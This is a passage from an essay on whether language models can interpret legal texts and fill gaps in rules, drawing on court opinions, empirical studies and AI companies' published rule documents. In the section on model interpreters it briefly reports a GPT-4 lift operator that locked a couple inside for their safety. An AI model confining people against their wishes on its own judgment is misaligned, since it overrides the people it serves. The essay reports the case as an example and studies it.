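The models agreed with the actual courts 54%, 53% and 46% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the test, since the judges themselves had split on these cases and o1 had written the summaries under instructions to make both sides equally strong. But the three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of their answers. They shared a leaning that the courts did not, perhaps because of the summaries or because companies train their models on similar texts. Agreement among models is therefore weak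 evidence that they are right.

### Whether a trampoline is landscaping

Judges have mostly consulted models about the meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, according to the court's opinion (Branch, 2024), a client sued a landscaper who had installed a ground-level trampoline in the client's backyard. The landscaper's insurer refused to defend him because it did not think this was "landscaping", and the appeals court decided for the insurer. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies?* describes a concurrence in which Judge Kevin Newsom, who also joined the opinion in full, asked whether language models could help courts interpret such terms.

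Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of texts, from novels to comment threads. He returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them. There he proposed a more modest role for models, alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. He does not want judges to ask ChatGPT to decide the case itself, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*.

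That limit is sensible, but it reduces how much a model can help. A judge who learns what "landscaping" usually means still has to decide whether the term includes trampolines.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, dispute the argument from training data. They think a model asked what a word means probably draws on what people have written about the word's meaning, such as dictionary entries and online discussions, and not on how people use the word. If they are right, when a judge uses a model to check a dictionary definition, the model's answer may itself be partly based on dictionaries.

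Researchers tested 15 AI models on 138 insurance disputes that other researchers had already put to more than 1,300 American native English speakers. In one dispute, Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of respondents thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her.

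The researchers asked each question in nine forms, including "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree" that he is not covered. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure overstates the models' unreliability, because double negatives confuse people too. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 disputes. But simpler changes also mattered. The rate at which the basic version of Llama-70B found coverage shifted by 44 percentage points when the researchers asked whether it agreed that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered". A lawyer could rephrase the question until the model gave the answer her client wanted.

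GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. Its responses to the plain yes-or-no question predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "covered". The 83% figure depended on a cut-off that the researchers chose after seeing the human answers. Purushothama and colleagues think an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of consulting a model. Whether it does depends on how accurate the alternative is, and they did not test how often a judge with a dictionary would predict the majority view. Tobia's experiments on "vehicle" give some reason to doubt that the judge would do much better.

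Most of these models were small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. The researchers also scored the first word of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. The results are evidence against Newsom's claim that a large amount of text is enough, but they do not show how well current models would do.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises an objection that would apply to any model, which is that asking for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for the question another judge, Joshua Deahl, asked a model, whether it harms a dog to be left in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, but less so for the trampoline. If 55% of people would call it landscaping and 45% would not, an answer of "yes" leaves out the split, which is the most useful fact. The model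 could report the split instead, but the judge would then have to decide what to do about it.

### Restoring a term that someone removed

The best evidence for models comes from an experiment with a known answer and a human baseline. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts and hid a negotiated term, usually one about what would happen if a certain event occurred. They then described such an event and asked people and models to predict the missing term. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did slightly better, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time, and their answers were consistent across different models and prompts.

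The models used the wording of the particular contract as well as standard terms. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of a contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and a third from the contract's language. The models also did well in a test on more than 100 further contracts.

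The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. That was still better than any human group, but parties who had bargained for an unusual term would have lost it in about two cases out of five. Like a general rule, a model that relies on what is typical will make its mistakes mainly at the expense of people with unusual arrangements.

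Supplying a missing term is also a further step beyond recovering a hidden one. The parties had considered and signed every hidden term. When a contract is silent, they may never have thought about the question, or they may have left it out because they could not agree. Arbel and Hoffman exclude cases of deliberate disagreement and argue that many other unwritten terms are probably just as recoverable. This is plausible where almost anyone would have chosen the same term, as almost any council would have let in the ambulance. It is less plausible for the toy car, because the council never formed a view that a model could recover.

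Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the method might extend to wills, treaties and perhaps statutes. Someone could delete the exception for emergency vehicles from a hundred real park bylaws and see how often a model restores it. This would be a useful test of how well models find exceptions that lawmakers thought of, but it would not cover the hardest cases, which lawmakers did not foresee.

A Thai experiment comes closer to testing a true gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from a bar examination. Where the marking regulation gave a rule, the examiners and models agreed closely. The regulation had no rule for an answer that left out a decisive citation, and there the examiners split two to one, while 22 of the 26 models adopted the majority's reading or came close to it.

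The models were more uniform than the people, but both readings were coherent, and a two-to-one majority does little to establish which was right. A developer who picks the model that agrees best with a panel of examiners also adopts the panel's majority reading, and drops the minority reading without anyone having argued against it.

Models can also know the law and still judge badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave models the qualifying examination for the Polish chamber that hears appeals about public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the written judgment. When other models marked the written judgments, their marks often differed from the official committee's.

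### When a model is stricter than judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like a judge but failed.

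They see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage and their argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. The argument about students is weak, because professional judges may be better than students at most of the job and still be too easily moved by a likeable defendant.

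Sympathy is also a poor example of a reason for an exception. An emergency is relevant to whether an ambulance should enter the park, but a war-crimes defendant's pleasant character doesn't affect whether the lower court applied the law correctly. GPT-4o may have been right to ignore the defendant's character, and we can't infer from this whether it would have turned away the ambulance.

In a later experiment, human judges and newer AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided which state's law governed a car accident. According to the University of Chicago Law School's summary of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the governing rules without a mistake. However, the researchers counted every departure from the law as an error. They acknowledged that when the law uses a flexible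 standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion that the standard allows. The result is good evidence that these models can apply settled law, but it is little evidence of how reliably they fill gaps, because a gap has no expected answer.

To test whether a model overlooks exceptions, researchers would have to vary both facts that should affect its judgment and facts that should not. For example, they could describe an ambulance that is either answering a call or returning empty, with a driver who is either polite or rude. A good judge would consider whether there was an emergency and ignore the driver's manners. Arbel and Hoffman took a step in this direction when they changed relevant terms in contracts and found that the models' predictions changed too.

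Experiments by Struchiner and colleagues showed that people can also be strict about wording. In another study, of rules written for AI systems, models tended to read the rules broadly.

### What AI companies leave to judgment

Like the council, AI companies cannot foresee every case when they write rules for their own models. The model has to follow the rules and also decide what they mean in unforeseen conversations.

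The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on judgment. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and leaves the model to weigh reasons in most other decisions. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for users to manipulate. But it says that rule-makers often fail to anticipate situations and that following rules rigidly can have bad results. It therefore prefers firm rules where mistakes would be very serious or where a model's judgment may not be robust enough.

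Anthropic gives a further reason that has no close parallel in law. Lawmakers do not normally have to worry that a narrow rule will change the character of the people who follow it, but a model trained to follow one even where it helps nobody may generalize from it. For instance, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings may come to prioritize protecting itself over helping the person.

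The absolute prohibitions apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude uses its judgment. Where the document is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering the text, Anthropic's explanations and its broader intentions. This is close to Dworkin's method for judges and has the same difficulty, because two interpretations may be equally coherent.

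OpenAI's Model Spec, in its December 2025 version, relies more on a ranking of instructions. Some rules hold whatever a developer or user asks for. Below them, a developer's instructions generally take priority over a user's, and at the bottom are defaults that the context can change. OpenAI spells this out because broad goals, such as helping users and avoiding harm, do not settle what to do when they conflict. If two of the highest rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. This works like a closure rule, and how well it works depends on the results of doing nothing. The Model Spec also relies on judgment, since models are expected to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter.

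### Disagreement among model interpreters

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied how models interpret such documents. They open with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When a couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic wanted to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

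The study concerns an earlier kind of constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic used in training. One copy of a model criticised another's responses against a principle, or judged which of two responses followed it better, and training then adjusted the model to fit those judgments. If the judging model interprets "harm" to include hurt feelings in one conversation and only physical injury in the next, training passes that inconsistency on to the final model. Legal systems limit such inconsistency through precedent, records of legislative debate and appeals, but He and colleagues found little like these in model training.

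Researchers rewrote 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution as rules about single responses, such as that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with chatbots, complied with the rules. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases for 20 of the 56 rules. For two rules, including the one about humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%. All five models tended to interpret the rules broadly, though the tendency varied by rule.

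To measure disagreement more finely, the researchers used entropy. If a fraction p of the interpreters say that a response complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all of them agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97.

One remedy was to prescribe a method of interpretation. The researchers took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations, first without guidance and then under each of 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. One strategy was to read the rules narrowly, another was to read them broadly, and the other ten resembled particular canons of interpretation. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no guidance. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few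 did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, although he and colleagues argue that it must lower disagreement or leave it unchanged, at least if the models follow instructions. Suppose nine of ten strategies imply that a response complies and one implies that it does not, for an entropy of 0.47. If we allow only that one and one of the other nine, the interpreters split evenly and entropy rises to 1. Disagreement is sure to disappear only if everyone uses a single strategy and applies it in the same way. Even with a single strategy, interpreters may differ, because a strategy is itself a general instruction that someone has to apply, as Hart said of canons.

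The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy, to simulate 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, it suggested ten revisions per round and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the other, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller model for wordings that produced agreement and stayed close to the original. The best revisions greatly reduced disagreement on the 5,000 conversations, which the researchers had not used to develop them.

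| Original requirement, shortened | Revised requirement, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
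| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The falls range from 72% to 95%. The first three revisions each turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something, which probably explains much of their success. Most conversations, for example, have nothing to do with torture. If a user asks for a soup recipe, interpreters can disagree about whether the recipe "opposes" torture, but they will all agree that it does not promote torture. The original constitution largely avoided this problem because it was used to choose the better of two responses, so some of the measured disagreement may come from turning comparisons into absolute requirements.

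The revisions may also have changed what the rules require. A neutral account of a slave market might satisfy the revised first rule but break the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, although He and colleagues acknowledge that revising a rule can change what it requires. Entropy also doesn't show which way the interpreters agree, so a rule that nearly every response breaks gets the same score as one that nearly every response satisfies.

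They acknowledge other limits. Their method rewards agreement, which is not the same as doing what the rule's author wanted. They chose the 12 strategies themselves, used only WildChat conversations, and did not account for good reasons to leave a rule vague. Twelve prompts to one model are also a weak substitute for 12 independent readers. The study gives companies good reason to look for disagreement before they train on a rule, but weaker reason to always remove it.

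Disagreement between models can also help companies find gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values, such as fairness and helping a business. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose behaviour diverged significantly in over 70,000 of the scenarios. When they checked OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios with high disagreement. The models they used to judge compliance often disagreed as well.

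A company can use this method without knowing the right answer in any scenario, because it only needs to find where models diverge. Plato gave officials ten years to report what his code left out, whereas this method could find some of the gaps in a set of rules before anyone relies on them. Divergence does not always indicate a gap, though, since companies may want their models to behave differently. The method would also miss any scenario that every model handles in the same wrong way.

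### Who may appoint the gap-filler

If Hart is right about judicial discretion, even a model that passed every test anyone can run would make law each time it filled a gap, so we would have to ask who gave it that power.

For contracts, Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name a model before any dispute arises. Private arbitration also relies on the parties' consent, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform. Consent is a good justification for using a model when both sides understood the clause and could have refused it. A criminal defendant or the child with the toy car has not agreed to a model, so a legislature would have to authorise its use in their cases.

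The choice of model also affects who wins. Pairs of models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study disagreed on 21% to 30% of their answers, so an official who chose between two of them could change the outcome of many hard cases. People who appoint judges have the same kind of influence, but they cannot replace every judge in the country overnight, as an official could replace a model through a software update.

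The losing party will also want reasons. Models write plausible ones, but Posner doubts that these reasons produced the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a model that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because it would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Elmer Palmer would lose his inheritance because texts like those in his case usually end that way, not because murderers should not profit from murder. The basis for a prediction matters more when a model decides cases than when it gives advice, since a driver who wants to know what a court will do may only need an accurate forecast.

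Human judges fall short here too, as they did in *Riggs* if Meyer is right about their motives. Posner describes a gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them. He sees a limitation in models learning only the official justifications, but a model that applied the reasons judges merely profess could also be an improvement.

The reply is fair about motives, but whatever the motives were, published reasons can constrain later judges, and a higher court can reject them. A model's reasons could serve the same purpose if some institution had the power to hold the model to them. A model doesn't come with such an institution, but legislators could create one.

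Mistakes can be harder to catch on appeal when courts share one AI model than when each has its own human judge. Suppose 100 towns face the same question, and it has a right answer. If each town has its own judge, and each judge has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, about 30 towns will get the wrong answer, and a higher court will notice that their decisions conflict. If all the towns use one model with a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes falls to 20, but there is a 20% chance that all 100 towns are wrong, with no conflicting decisions for a higher court to notice. Appealing to another model might not help much if it has a similar leaning, as most of the models in the Thai experiment did.

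An AI company writes the rules that govern its models, trains the models that interpret those rules, and decides whether the interpretations were acceptable. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI constitution, and they cast over 38,000 votes. But He and colleagues object that exercises of this kind lack the elections, judicial review and public records that make lawmakers accountable. Companies can reply that they are making a product, not governing a country, and that customers can go elsewhere. This reply is stronger for a chatbot that suggests recipes than for one that a court or a welfare office relies on.

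One compromise would be to use models for routine cases and people for unusual ones. An article that Jotwell reviews draws a related distinction between "codified" justice, which applies standard procedures to the facts, and "equitable" justice, in which a judge exercises discretion in an individual case. But somebody has to notice that a case is unusual before sending it to a judge, and the system, like a catalogue of microdirectives, may have no category for what makes it unusual. Letting either party demand a human judge would help, although it would cost more and depend on people knowing that they could ask.

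In his lecture, Posner said that in a close case he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". Virginia's highest court permanently removed a judge, James Shull, who had tossed a coin in a child custody case. His removal rather supports Posner's view, since there was a person to hold responsible and a court with the authority to do so. A town that let a model fill the gaps in its bylaws would need to settle beforehand who could remove the model and who would reopen the cases it had decided.
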